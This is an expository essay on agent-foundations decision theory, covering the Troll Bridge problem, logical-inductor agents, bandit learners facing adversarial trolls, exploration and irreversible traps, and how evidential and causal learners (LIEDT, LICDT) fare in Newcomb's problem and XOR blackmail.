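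Demski claims in *Troll Bridge* that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor eventually refuses to cross, even though logical inductors seem promising for this problem. They do not become certain of a statement that has no proof or disproof, so the agent can treat the inconsistency of PA as a small risk. It can also learn from a record of safe crossings. On Demski's account, the agent may cross for a long time and collect +10 in nearly every round, but it stops when it finds the Löbian proof.

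The proof can lead the agent to stop crossing even after a thousand safe crossings. It doesn't contradict them, because the argument is about late rounds, when the market has had time to incorporate the proof. After the agent stops, it crosses only when exploring, and all of those crossings end in explosions.

*Troll Bridge* omits the proof of this claim because it is more complicated than the others. Demski (2017) sketched an earlier version in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, but warned that he had not checked it in detail. In the sketch, the troll punishes exploration. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time to choose a policy, then runs it for longer and uses the policy to determine how to act on the resulting prices.

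Suppose that, by the time the agent chooses its policy for round n, the inductor has a proof that crossing in that round yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses. If n is large enough, the prices reflect the proof, so the agent has chosen a policy of staying. It must therefore be crossing as an exploration step, which yields −10. So for every large enough n, if such a proof exists, its conclusion is true, and by Löb's theorem the conclusion holds without assuming that a proof exists. The agent can tell whether n is large enough by checking how consistent its prices are. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the agent's refusal to cross, because the time allowed for choosing must keep growing for the agent to learn anything, and eventually it is long enough to find the proof.

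Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, was not convinced. In a comment on the post, Christiano said that both "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care, and proposed a test case in which one trader starts with 90 percent of the market's money and trades to get the agent to cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 100 percent as soon as a proof appears, this trader would immediately lose all its money. If prices only rise quickly towards 100 percent, Demski expected the same outcome but could see how the slower rise might block the argument.

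No complete proof seems to have appeared since. The claim is best treated as a plausible conjecture whose truth may depend on exactly how the market treats proved sentences. The claim also doesn't specify when the agent would stop crossing. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only in the long run and may take a very long time to show up, so an agent could cross profitably for any practical length of time before refusing.

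### Can the agent escape by thinking less?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* argued that its proof fails for an agent with a limited proof search, under either of two readings of "PA proves B" in the first step. If it means that a proof exists somewhere, the agent may not have found it. The agent might then still think crossing is a good bet and choose to cross, so step 4 fails. If it means that the agent's search can find a proof of B, step 4 works, but the search can find only finitely many theorems. A system with so few theorems cannot contain PA, and Löb's theorem applies only to systems that do.

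Demski replied that a theorem prover with limited resources can still prove a version of Löb's theorem about itself, and referred the commenter to work by Andrew Critch. Bounded versions of the theorem replace "PA proves X" with "PA proves X within a certain length". This removes the commenter's second difficulty, because the reasoning still takes place in full PA and only the proofs being reasoned about have a length limit. Demski granted that the details are more complicated. In particular, nothing guarantees that a limited search will find the right proof.

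So an agent with a small enough limit does escape, but that is hard to use as a design. Another commenter suggested giving the agent the option to stop thinking about a subject when the line of thought looks harmful. Demski objected that ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it can act, so an agent that can stop partway needs some further theory of when to stop. The agent would also have to stop early, because the proof of B is short, but an agent's estimates usually take time to become reasonable.

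The commenter also suggested that the agent could find the proof, see that it was harmful, and restore its earlier beliefs. But the restored agent would follow the same path to the same proof unless something changed its path, and it might be able to deduce from that change what it was meant to forget. Forgetting can also make things worse. Demski imagines a powerful being that rewards one action and punishes all others, but only if the agent has noticed the scheme. An agent that notices the scheme and then forgets it can still be punished, but no longer knows how to earn the reward.

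### Capping the bets

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) takes up Christiano's test case and describes a market in which the determined trader wins. The post first explains why an ordinary logical inductor probably fails. The standard construction gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could lose more than that budget. The possible loss is calculated over the possibilities that the published theorems leave open. Once a sentence has a published proof, it is true in all of those possibilities, so buying it carries no risk and the budget doesn't limit the purchase.

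A small trader can exploit this by waiting for a proof of B to appear and then buying the largest number of shares it can write down. Its order outweighs all the others and sharply raises the price of B, so the agent refuses to cross. A proof of B would therefore make the agent act in a way that makes B true, which is the implication needed to apply Löb's theorem.

The same loophole affects the 5-and-10 example, in which one rich trader kept an agent from taking a ten-dollar bill. If a proof appears that taking the ten yields ten dollars, a small trader can place an enormous bet on it and overwhelm the rich one. *Passing Troll Bridge* concludes that the supposed proof that a rich trader can keep the agent taking the five-dollar bill is invalid for standard logical inductors.

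The post proposes capping the number of shares a trader can buy or sell at once, whether or not the trade is risky. The cap is the trader's starting budget plus its winnings so far, counted in the worst case that the published theorems allow. A trader with a budget of $5 and worst-case winnings of $3 could trade at most eight shares, even of a sentence with a published proof. The market would cut an order for a hundred shares to eight.

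The designer then adds a rich trader called the enforcer, which bets that crossing pays well. The enforcer waits until the market's estimate for staying has settled to within 0.1 points of its true value, 0. It then buys whatever it needs to keep the expected payoff of crossing above 0.1, spending its entire budget if necessary. As long as the enforcer has enough money, the agent chooses to cross in every round where it doesn't explore.

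The enforcer's bets are also profitable. It pays at most 51 cents for a share that is worth $1 after a safe crossing and nothing after an explosion, and the market refunds the bet if the agent stays. With exploration in 2 rounds out of 100, as before, the agent crosses by choice 98 percent of the time and by exploration 1 percent of the time. At that price, the enforcer gains 49 cents when the agent crosses by choice and loses 51 cents when it crosses by exploration, for an average profit of between 47 and 48 cents per share. The other traders, who sell it these shares, lose the same amount. To push the price down, they would need a higher cap than the enforcer's and would have to reach it while losing money on average.

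The cap breaks the Löbian argument at its first step. If a proof of B appeared, other traders would want to buy huge quantities of B, but their caps would limit them and the enforcer could absorb their orders. The price of crossing would stay high, the agent would cross by choice, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof of B would therefore no longer make B true, so Löb's theorem does not apply. If PA proves only truths, no proof of B will arise in some other way either, because B is false in every round in which the agent crosses safely.

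The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that news of safe crossings reaches the market as readily as news of explosions. If the theorem-proving process published explosions promptly but held back most safe crossings, the enforcer could go broke while betting correctly. An agent that sees its payoff immediately after each round avoids this problem. The second assumption is a conjecture that a gambler in a losing game against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up. This is related to the well-known result that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke. *Passing Troll Bridge* expresses great confidence in the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

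The capped market is also not quite a logical inductor. When a sentence has a published proof but its price is still slightly below $1, a trader could make unlimited profits by placing ever larger bets. The cap prevents traders inside the market from doing this and closing the gap. According to the post, all the useful properties in *Logical Induction* survive, because the traders used to prove them either stay within the cap already or need only small changes to do so. The post calls its solution "horribly hacky" and says the right one probably wouldn't use exploration steps.

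In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski objects that an agent reasoning this way crosses only because it gives proved sentences a probability below 1. Such an agent passes up a sure profit from betting on those sentences. Raising the probabilities to 1 would improve its beliefs by the usual standards, but it would also make the agent refuse to cross. Demski knows of no principle of good reasoning that favours keeping them below 1, and so regards doing so as an exception made for one problem. Demski therefore wants a solution that lets the agent cross while still giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved.

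The looseness does little harm, as Demski admits, and seems worth accepting for +10 a round. But the designer has to know in advance that crossing is the right choice and pick an enforcer to match. The construction does make the outcome depend on the agent's starting beliefs, represented here by the enforcer's wealth. By Demski's own test, a genuine Troll Bridge is one that the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs. If the gambling conjecture is true, an agent built on the capped market would not face one.

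## Do ordinary learning algorithms face the same problem?

The agents that refuse to cross because of a Löbian proof all reason about logic, whereas most learning programs just try actions, record the payoffs and repeat what has worked. In *Musings on Exploration*, Diffractor argues that some version of Troll Bridge defeats nearly all of these programs too. If that is right, the problem counts equally against almost anything that learns, so it is not a special argument against EDT.

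Diffractor looks for something a troll could detect in each of the standard algorithms for multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might pay more, and each algorithm does this differently.

### Random exploration and two self-confirming beliefs

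The simplest algorithms keep an average payoff for each action and take the action with the highest average, except when they explore at random. The troll that causes trouble for them is the one that punishes exploration.

As with the agent that explored in 2 rounds out of 100, the averages depend on what the agent already believes. Suppose the agent explores in 10 percent of rounds, split evenly between crossing and staying. Over 100 rounds, an agent that deliberately crosses collects 90 × 10 − 5 × 10 = 850 points from 95 crossings, or about +8.9 each, so it keeps crossing. An agent that deliberately stays crosses only in the 5 exploratory rounds, when the bridge explodes, so it keeps staying.

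Each belief leads to evidence that supports it. The agent that crosses earns 8.5 points a round and the agent that stays loses half a point a round, although they run the same program at the same bridge. More exploration doesn't help the agent that stays, because it only adds explosions. If the agents explored in more than two-thirds of rounds, even the one that crosses would lose its belief in crossing, since exploratory crossings would outnumber deliberate ones.

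Luck can decide which belief an agent ends up with. Suppose it starts with an estimate of +1 for crossing and counts this as one past observation. A deliberate first crossing raises the average to (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, while an exploratory one lowers it to (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5, after which the agent never again crosses by choice. About one in 18 such agents settles permanently on staying, either because of the first crossing or because of later runs of bad luck. With a starting estimate of −1, all of them do.

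### Optimism, curiosity and Thompson sampling

Other algorithms explore by overestimating actions they have rarely tried. One that Diffractor considers also returns to neglected actions on a schedule. The number of these returns grows roughly logarithmically with time, so it only about doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. The troll for this algorithm blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of the schedule. If the agent also starts by greatly underestimating the value of crossing, it converges to staying. The explosions become so rare that they barely reduce the average reward per round, but the agent keeps missing the +10.

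A third family scores each action by adding the payoff the agent expects now to the value of information, which is an estimate of how much the knowledge gained would be worth later. Suppose an agent expects −2 from crossing but values the information at 5. The total is 3, so it crosses. If a troll blows up the bridge whenever the value of information exceeds 1, the bridge explodes. The agent then lowers its estimate of the payoff from crossing, and after enough explosions there seems to be little left to learn, so it stops crossing. An agent that already expected +8 and valued the information at only 0.2 would cross the same bridge safely.

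Diffractor initially made an exception for Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration clause. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) describe a general form in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent keeps a probability for each hypothesis about its environment and draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. It explores because it sometimes draws a hypothesis it thinks unlikely.

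A commenter objected that an agent using Thompson sampling still randomises, only over beliefs instead of actions, and is therefore vulnerable. Diffractor answered that the troll needs crossing to have two distinct causes, choosing and exploring, and Thompson sampling has a single rule for both. But Diffractor conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though it ranks another action higher.

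That concession seems to settle the dispute. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, that crossing always pays +10 and that it always pays −10, and gives the first a probability of 0.4. Crossing then has an expected payoff of −2, so staying ranks higher, but each round the agent still has a 40 percent chance of drawing the first hypothesis and crossing. When it crosses, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent concludes that crossing always pays −10. If it had started at 0.6, crossing would have ranked higher, the first crossing would have been safe, and the agent would have concluded that crossing always pays +10. There are again two self-confirming beliefs, and which one the agent reaches depends on whether its starting probability is above or below one half. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling eventually comes close to acting optimally, but they assume that the true environment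 is among the agent's hypotheses, and neither hypothesis here describes a troll that reads the agent's rankings.

People may face the same problem. Diffractor imagines a troll that blows up the bridge whenever a person is thinking of doing something unusual to see what happens. Diffractor wouldn't be surprised if a person who didn't know how the troll works also learned to avoid the bridge.

Research on bandit algorithms contains a similar formal result. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) consider an adversary that sets the learner's losses in response to its past actions. They measure policy regret, which is the learner's total loss minus what it would have lost by repeating the best single action in every round, with the adversary responding to those actions instead. They prove that for every learner, some adversary makes policy regret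 grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In their proof, the adversary picks an action that the learner has some nonzero chance p of taking in the first round. If the learner takes it, the learner loses 1 point in every later round, whatever it does next. The learner therefore loses about p points a round on average, while a player that always took a different action would lose nothing.

Arora and colleagues also build an adversary for EXP3, a popular algorithm that recalculates its probability of choosing each action after every round. The adversary runs the same calculation and sets each action's loss equal to that action's current probability. Actions that EXP3 favours therefore bring larger losses, so its probabilities drift towards equality. With two actions, EXP3 ends up losing about half a point a round. A player that stuck to one action would lose far less, because each loss would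 lower the probability calculated for that action, and so the size of later losses.

These adversaries need to know the learner's program and its past actions, but not its reason for any particular action. The result therefore applies to every learner, which makes it broader than Diffractor's argument in one respect. Arora and colleagues' remedy for adversaries with short memories is to repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average. This wouldn't help at the bridge, because the troll has no memory and responds to the agent's reason for crossing now.

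### Why Demski considers this a different problem

Demski agrees that a troll can keep a learner from crossing, but denies that this is the point of Troll Bridge. A learner that does no logical reasoning can cross if it initially values crossing highly enough. Such a learner "just starts out crossing, and happily crosses all the time" (*Troll Bridge*). An agent that respects logic refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs, because the Löbian proof overrides them.

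A troll could make the learner's failure equally inevitable by also punishing unjustified optimism. Demski considers one that blows up the bridge unless the agent has a record of good crossings to justify another. A pessimist gets blown up for exploring and an optimist for having no evidence, so no agent can make a first safe crossing and start building that record. But in this case the learner is right to stay away. Demski compares it to someone who sensibly stops putting a hand in the fire after getting burned every time.

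Demski requires that a real Troll Bridge defeat the agent whatever its starting beliefs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* adds that there must also be a sense that the agent could simply cross and be fine. The troll that punishes only exploration doesn't meet the first requirement, and the troll that also demands a record doesn't meet the second.

The two writers are mostly arguing about different things. Diffractor is defending agents with exploration steps against the charge that the bridge exposes a fault peculiar to them, and the examples of trolls for other algorithms are a good rebuttal. Those examples don't address the Löbian proof, which none of these learners can find. Nearly the same troll can face both kinds of agent, but an agent that finds the proof refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start, while the learners refuse only for some starting beliefs.

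Demski's reply leaves the designer of a learner with a difficulty. A favourable starting belief gets the agent across the bridge, but the designer has to know that such a belief is warranted for this bridge. Giving every untried action a high starting value would also get the agent across, but it would make the agent try every dangerous action at least once.

### Do infra-Bayesian agents face a real Troll Bridge?

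Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. According to a 2021 interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP, it is meant for agents whose true environment may not be among the hypotheses they can consider, and for environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it will do later. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them, while an infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set.

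Demski, who wants a solution that respects logic, wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic and that it wasn't clear how to make it do so. In the comments, Kosoy asked for a concrete scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski did not claim that one exists and had none to offer, because nobody knew how to pose an interesting version of Troll Bridge to an agent that doesn't respect logic. The obvious version is a troll that punishes exploration, which Demski had already set aside.

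Demski also thought that infra-Bayesian agents and other learners might well handle Troll Bridge correctly, because they would eventually discard any model of the world that did badly there. A very capable learner presumably reasons logically internally, even if its learning algorithm doesn't explicitly use logic. It might then cross the bridge without anyone understanding how its reasoning avoided the Löbian proof. Demski wanted that understanding, but would not say that safe AI probably depends on it. Kosoy suggested studying the problem in infra-Bayesian modal logic, a logical version of the theory, but did not know what the result would be. No such study seems to have appeared.

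In the simple version, suppose an infra-Bayesian agent considers a safe bridge and an exploding one both possible, and assigns them no probabilities. Its worst case is −10 if it crosses and 0 if it stays, so it stays and learns nothing further. Suppose instead that the agent knows the troll's rule and can tell deliberate crossing from exploration when it compares policies. Crossing deliberately then yields +10 even in the worst case, so the agent crosses. The outcome depends on which possibilities the agent started with, so this is not a real Troll Bridge by Demski's first test.

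Aryal and colleagues have since built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. They did not test it on Troll Bridge, but one of their experiments measures the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case planning. The agent chooses between two arms. One gives 1 point with probability 0.7, and the other gives 1 point with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, choosing the better arm can also lose the agent 1,000 points.

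When 99 percent of worlds were risky but the ordinary Bayesian agents started out 99 percent sure of being in a safe one, their catastrophe rate was about 65 percent, and Thompson sampling barely changed it. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the world being risky, had a rate of 4 percent. The same caution would keep an agent off a harmless bridge, and it lowered the infra-Bayesian agent's score when 99 percent of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agents were correctly informed. In that case the infra-Bayesian agent fell a median of 39.6 points short of the best policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected payoff.

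### Forced exploration and irreversible harm

Although Diffractor rejects Troll Bridge as an argument against forced exploration, *Musings on Exploration* opposes forced exploration because some mistakes are permanent, such as an agent overwriting its own source code with random bits. When the bridge explodes, by contrast, the agent loses 10 points and returns for the next round. Demski's example of a permanent mistake is pressing a button that destroys the world. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing it each round has a 63 percent chance of having pressed it after 1,000 rounds, and a 99 percent chance after 5,000.

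Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. It applies to agents with a seemingly modest guarantee that, in any environment a computer could simulate, they will eventually do about as well as is still possible from wherever they have ended up. With probability 1, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. For an agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing most of its other abilities as well.

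The proof relies on the agent never being able to give up on any course of action. If it stopped trying one after the hundredth attempt, it could be in an environment that looks exactly like the real one until the hundred-and-first attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent with the guarantee has to do well in that environment too, so it must keep trying everything, and sooner or later it tries something fatal. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no such permanent maximum. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would make him fly, which he never found out because he never tried it.

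Cohen and colleagues say that Thompson sampling is one of the algorithms that end this way. Even if Diffractor's exception for Thompson sampling had withstood the commenter's objection, it would have protected the algorithm only from trolls.

An agent can instead explore only when the information seems worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. The agent values each later reward at 90 percent of the one before. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it explores. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Further attempts are then no longer worth the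 reward the agent would give up, so it stops exploring.

Diffractor expects that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove a forced exploration step, because by its own estimates it would do better without one. A commenter doubted this, arguing that an agent that recognised its exploration as useful would keep it, and that with the chicken rule it isn't clear how the agent could compare its options once the rule was gone. Another commenter suggested that agents could learn mostly by simulating the exploration of similar but simpler agents, so that few would have to take the risk themselves. Diffractor found this interesting, but pointed out that the standard agents built on logical inductors still explore infinitely often.

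There is still a strong reason to want some exploration. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. The paper shows that bad starting probabilities (its prior) can stop AIXI from ever exploring. For an arbitrary policy, the paper's "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to a hell hypothesis, on which any departure from that policy brings zero reward forever.

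Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the hell hypothesis starts with a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent. Departing from the policy can be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obeying. While it obeys, the hell hypothesis makes the same predictions as the agent's other beliefs combined, so no observation lowers its probability. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such a prior can keep the agent on any arm of a bandit problem that has a nonzero expected reward. The result still stands, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites it as a notable case of AIXI failing to learn to act optimally.

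An agent with a dogmatic prior in favour of staying would refuse to cross a bridge with no troll under it. One forced crossing would refute the hell hypothesis and free the agent to cross, but at the exploration-punishing bridge it would seem to confirm the hypothesis. Leike and Hutter accept that adding exploration overcomes a bad prior in the long run, but they warn that the agent then has to take actions it knows are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous".

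Diffractor admits that AIXI can get stuck in this way, and proposes that the agent defer to a human early on whenever it suspects a trap. Later, it could rule out most imaginary traps with evidence from elsewhere, just as small tests show what a full nuclear arsenal would do. A law of physics that applied to only one action would also need a longer description, so an agent like AIXI would assign it a lower probability. The commenter who discussed traps in most detail was less confident, because a hypothesis can predict well until the critical moment and only then diverge, so no earlier evidence would help. And if controlled vacuum collapse were the only escape from the heat death of the universe, the experiments needed to learn how to do it might set off an uncontrolled one.

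Cohen and colleagues develop the idea of deferring to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor choose its actions. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. The mentor needn't be an expert but must not do anything disastrous.

Even with Mentee, a troll could detect the rounds in which the mentor chooses, because Mentee's program marks them, and blow up the bridge in exactly those rounds. A Mentee that started out pessimistic about crossing would then see every crossing end in an explosion, however wise its mentor, and would settle on staying.

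## Do causal and evidential agents that learn by exploring fare differently?

The bandit learners that got across the bridge learned evidentially, by averaging the results of all their crossings, both exploratory and deliberate. A causal learner would instead use only its exploratory crossings, on the grounds that an experiment is a better guide to what an action causes. Two agents that use a logical inductor, the betting market of Garrabrant and colleagues, allow an exact comparison.

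### LIEDT and LICDT

Both agents treat the inductor's prices as their probabilities, and both explore using a sentence S that refers to its own price, like the earlier sentence about a price of 50 cents. S is true if and only if its price is below a small number ε, such as 0.1. The price settles close to ε, S is true in about a fraction ε of rounds, and no fast trader can predict which rounds those will be.

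When S is true, the agent explores by taking whichever action it least expects of itself while exploring. With two actions, this makes it take each one in at least a share ε/2 of rounds in the long run. When S is false, the agent chooses:

- LIEDT takes the action a with the highest expected payoff given that it takes a.
- LICDT takes the action a with the highest expected payoff given that it takes a and S is true.

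LICDT works like a clinical trial. If patients decide for themselves whether to take a drug, the healthier ones may be more likely to take it, which would make the drug look better than it is. Assigning the drug by coin toss prevents this. S plays the role of the coin toss in LICDT, where exploring is meant to separate the action from everything that usually accompanies it, such as a predictor's guess.

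Demski found that LIEDT can end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where one would expect it to take one box and LICDT to take both. Demski also found that LICDT can end up paying a blackmailer when the correct choice under causal decision theory is to refuse.

### A predictor that knows no more than the agent

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor. It therefore gives one-boxing the same probability p that the agent does, and it puts 10 points in the opaque box with probability p. The transparent box holds 1 point. On average the agent gets:

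```
one-boxing:   10p - 1 + 1 = 10p
two-boxing:   10p + 1
```

Demski leaves out the constant, which doesn't affect the choice, and writes the payoff as 10p − 1 for one-boxing and 10p for two-boxing. The agent can read p from its own market before it acts, so p is a known number that is the same in both payoffs. Exploration makes the agent take both actions often enough to learn their payoffs. LIEDT learns that two-boxing is always worth 1 point more, and it converges to two-boxing whenever it isn't exploring.

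Two-boxing greatly lowers the agent's average score. Suppose the agent explores in 10 percent of rounds, split evenly between the actions. If it two-boxes by choice, p is 0.05 and it averages 0.45 points a round on Demski's scale. If it one-boxed by choice, p would be 0.95 and it would average 8.55.

Exploration leads the agent to two-box, which is the worse habit. Suppose the agent starts out one-boxing, so the predictor nearly always fills the opaque box. Occasionally the agent explores by taking both boxes. The predictor cannot predict this, so the opaque box is just as likely to be full, and the agent gains a point. Two-boxing looks profitable because the exploration is uncorrelated with the prediction. Once the agent two-boxes regularly, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, but the agent still finds in every round that two-boxing beats one-boxing by a point.

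Garrabrant gives a similar example with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an evidential agent of this kind plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 5. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent predicts this and cooperates too, so the agent usually gets 3. The opponent doesn't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gets 5 from them and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too, which leaves the agent with 1.

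The result changes if the predictor knows what the agent will actually do, even when the agent explores. One-boxing is then worth 9 on Demski's scale and two-boxing 0. The agents see these payoffs whether they explore or choose, so LIEDT and LICDT both take one box. Now suppose the predictor foresees the actual action in only a fraction q of rounds and uses p in the rest. One-boxing is then worth 10q − 1 more than two-boxing, so both agents should learn to one-box if q is above 0.1.

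Ordinary reinforcement learners have the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learners that estimate a value for each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They call a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable when the predictor reads the policy but not the action, because once the predictor expects one-boxing, taking both boxes pays more. Bell and colleagues prove that these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, and that in some environments they cannot converge to any optimal policy.

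An agent that compares whole policies can avoid this. Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box, a possible $10 in the opaque box and a predictor that reads the agent's policy with some accuracy. One-boxing is better when the accuracy is above 55 percent, and two-boxing is better below that. The agent chose the better policy at each accuracy they simulated. However, they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to learn anything, whereas LIEDT's error arises during learning.

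### XOR Blackmail

Causal decision theory is usually thought to get the right answer in XOR Blackmail, and evidential decision theory the wrong one. Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma* describes an honest and excellent predictor who wants money and writes to the owner of an apartment building. According to the letter, exactly one of two statements is true (an "exclusive or", or XOR): the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the building already has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to deal with. The predictor did not put the termites there.

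An evidential owner pays. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so paying is much better news. A causal owner refuses, because sending money to a stranger doesn't affect whether there are termites. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that more self-knowledge doesn't help the evidential owner, who pays even when already certain of paying.

Suppose one building in a hundred has termites. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the building has no termites, so the predictor collects $1,000 from 99 of every 100 such owners. An owner who would refuse gets the letter only when the building has termites. Termites are equally common in both kinds of owners' buildings, so paying does not make them less likely.

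Demski's version replaces the termites with a disaster that has probability 0.01 and costs 2 points, and the blackmailer asks for 1 point. The payoffs are:

```
no disaster, agent refuses:    0
no disaster, agent pays:      -1
disaster, agent refuses:      -2
disaster, agent pays:         -3
```

The blackmailer foresees everything the agent does, including when it explores, and sends the letter only if exactly one of "the agent pays" and "the disaster happens" is true. Whenever LICDT gets a letter and explores, either it pays, there is no disaster and it loses 1, or it refuses, there is a disaster and it loses 2. It therefore learns to pay. Leaving exploration aside, an agent that pays loses 1.01 points a round on average, while one that refuses loses 0.02.

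Over all rounds, payment has no effect on how often disasters happen. But LICDT takes its observations into account before choosing, so it learns only from rounds in which it got a letter, and the blackmailer picks those rounds. Similarly, a randomized trial could make a useless drug look effective if someone removed the records of every treated patient who got worse and every untreated patient who recovered.

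If the blackmailer cannot foresee exploration, LICDT and LIEDT both learn the right answer, which is to refuse to pay. Suppose the agent has been paying, so that letters arrive only when no disaster is coming. When it explores by refusing, nothing bad happens and it saves a point, so it learns to refuse. After that, letters arrive only with disasters, and an exploratory payment turns a loss of 2 into a loss of 3, so it keeps refusing.

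In both problems, what the predictor can foresee matters more than whether the agent is causal or evidential. Demski expects both kinds of agent to one-box and pay when the predictor foresees exploration, and to two-box and refuse to pay when it doesn't, though he did not prove all of this.

Demski thinks LIEDT and LICDT are faithful to EDT and CDT, though one could object that they are just poor versions, and that the usual comparisons of the theories are incomplete. EDT takes one box only if the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. A logical inductor learns its agent's general policy, and a predictor of equal power can use only that policy, so the choice gives the agent no new evidence about the prediction. When a predictor knows more about the agent's action than the agent does, the action is evidence about the prediction, and an agent that learns causes by experiment will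 treat the prediction as an effect of its action. Demski proposes the general rule that if learning about an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action.

### When the two agents agree

Suppose LIEDT has settled on one action and takes the others only when exploring. All its evidence about the others comes from exploration, so its estimates for them are the same as LICDT's. The agents can disagree only about the action LIEDT has settled on. LIEDT estimates that action's value from every occasion on which it takes the action, while LICDT uses only the occasions when it is exploring. Their estimates match if the environment responds the same way to explored and chosen actions, which Demski makes part of his definition of a fair decision problem.

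Demski's proof covers only a simple case, in which each action has a different payoff that depends on nothing else and stays the same from round to round. Both agents eventually take the best action whenever they aren't exploring, because exploration keeps supplying evidence about every action until their estimates rank the actions correctly.

The outcome is less clear when payoffs also depend on how likely the agent is to take each action, as they do with the equal-power predictor. There may be several stable patterns of behaviour, and the agents might settle on different ones or on none. Demski conjectures, but could not prove, that LIEDT and LICDT can reach the same stable patterns if each is given a suitable logical inductor. The conjecture assumes that the payoff depends only on the action taken and the inductor's probabilities for the actions, and that it varies smoothly with those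 probabilities.

### Three trolls

Troll Bridge breaks the assumption that the environment treats explored and chosen actions alike. The examples below show how much this can matter and that it can hurt either agent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agents learn only from frequencies. A full LIEDT would also reason about proofs and, according to *Troll Bridge*, would eventually stop crossing. Each agent explores in 10 of 100 rounds, crossing in five and staying in five, and chooses in the other 90.

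| Troll | Explored crossing | Chosen crossing | Explored staying | Chosen staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes explored crossing | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishes chosen crossing | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishes all exploration | −10 | +10 | −20 | 0 |

At the bridge where the troll punishes explored crossing, LIEDT does exactly as well as the bandit learners, averaging 8.5 points a round if it starts out crossing and −0.5 if it starts out staying. LICDT always ends up averaging −0.5. Whatever it believed at the start, it never crosses by choice, because exploration soon replaces that belief with a record of explosions.

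Now suppose the troll leaves explorers alone and blows up the bridge under anyone who crosses by choice. LICDT's experiments all go well, so it crosses in all 90 of its free rounds. It loses 900 points in those rounds and gains 50 from exploring, for an average of −8.5 a round. The 90 explosions don't affect its estimate because they didn't happen while it was exploring.

LIEDT does count those explosions. Each one lowers its average for crossing, and once the average is below 0 it stays by choice until a few safe explored crossings have raised the average again. Over time, it crosses by choice about as often as it crosses by exploring. The gains and losses roughly cancel out, so it hovers near 0 points a round. (An agent that always stayed by choice would do slightly better, at 0.5.)

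The troll that punishes all exploration reverses the ranking. It differs from the first troll only in that it also fines explored staying 20 points. LICDT now compares −10 for crossing with −20 for staying, so it chooses to cross. It earns 900 points from its chosen crossings and loses 150 from exploring, for an average of 7.5 per round. If LIEDT starts out staying, it averages the five fines with 90 chosen stays that score 0, which gives about −1.05 for staying. It crosses only when exploring, for an average of −10, so it keeps staying and averages −1.5 points per round. If it had started out crossing, it would have matched LICDT's 7.5.

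LICDT succeeds here by luck, because its estimates for both actions are wrong when it chooses deliberately, and the fine happens to make it rank them correctly. A designer who knew the troll's rule could pick the better agent for each bridge, but would have little need for an agent that learns.

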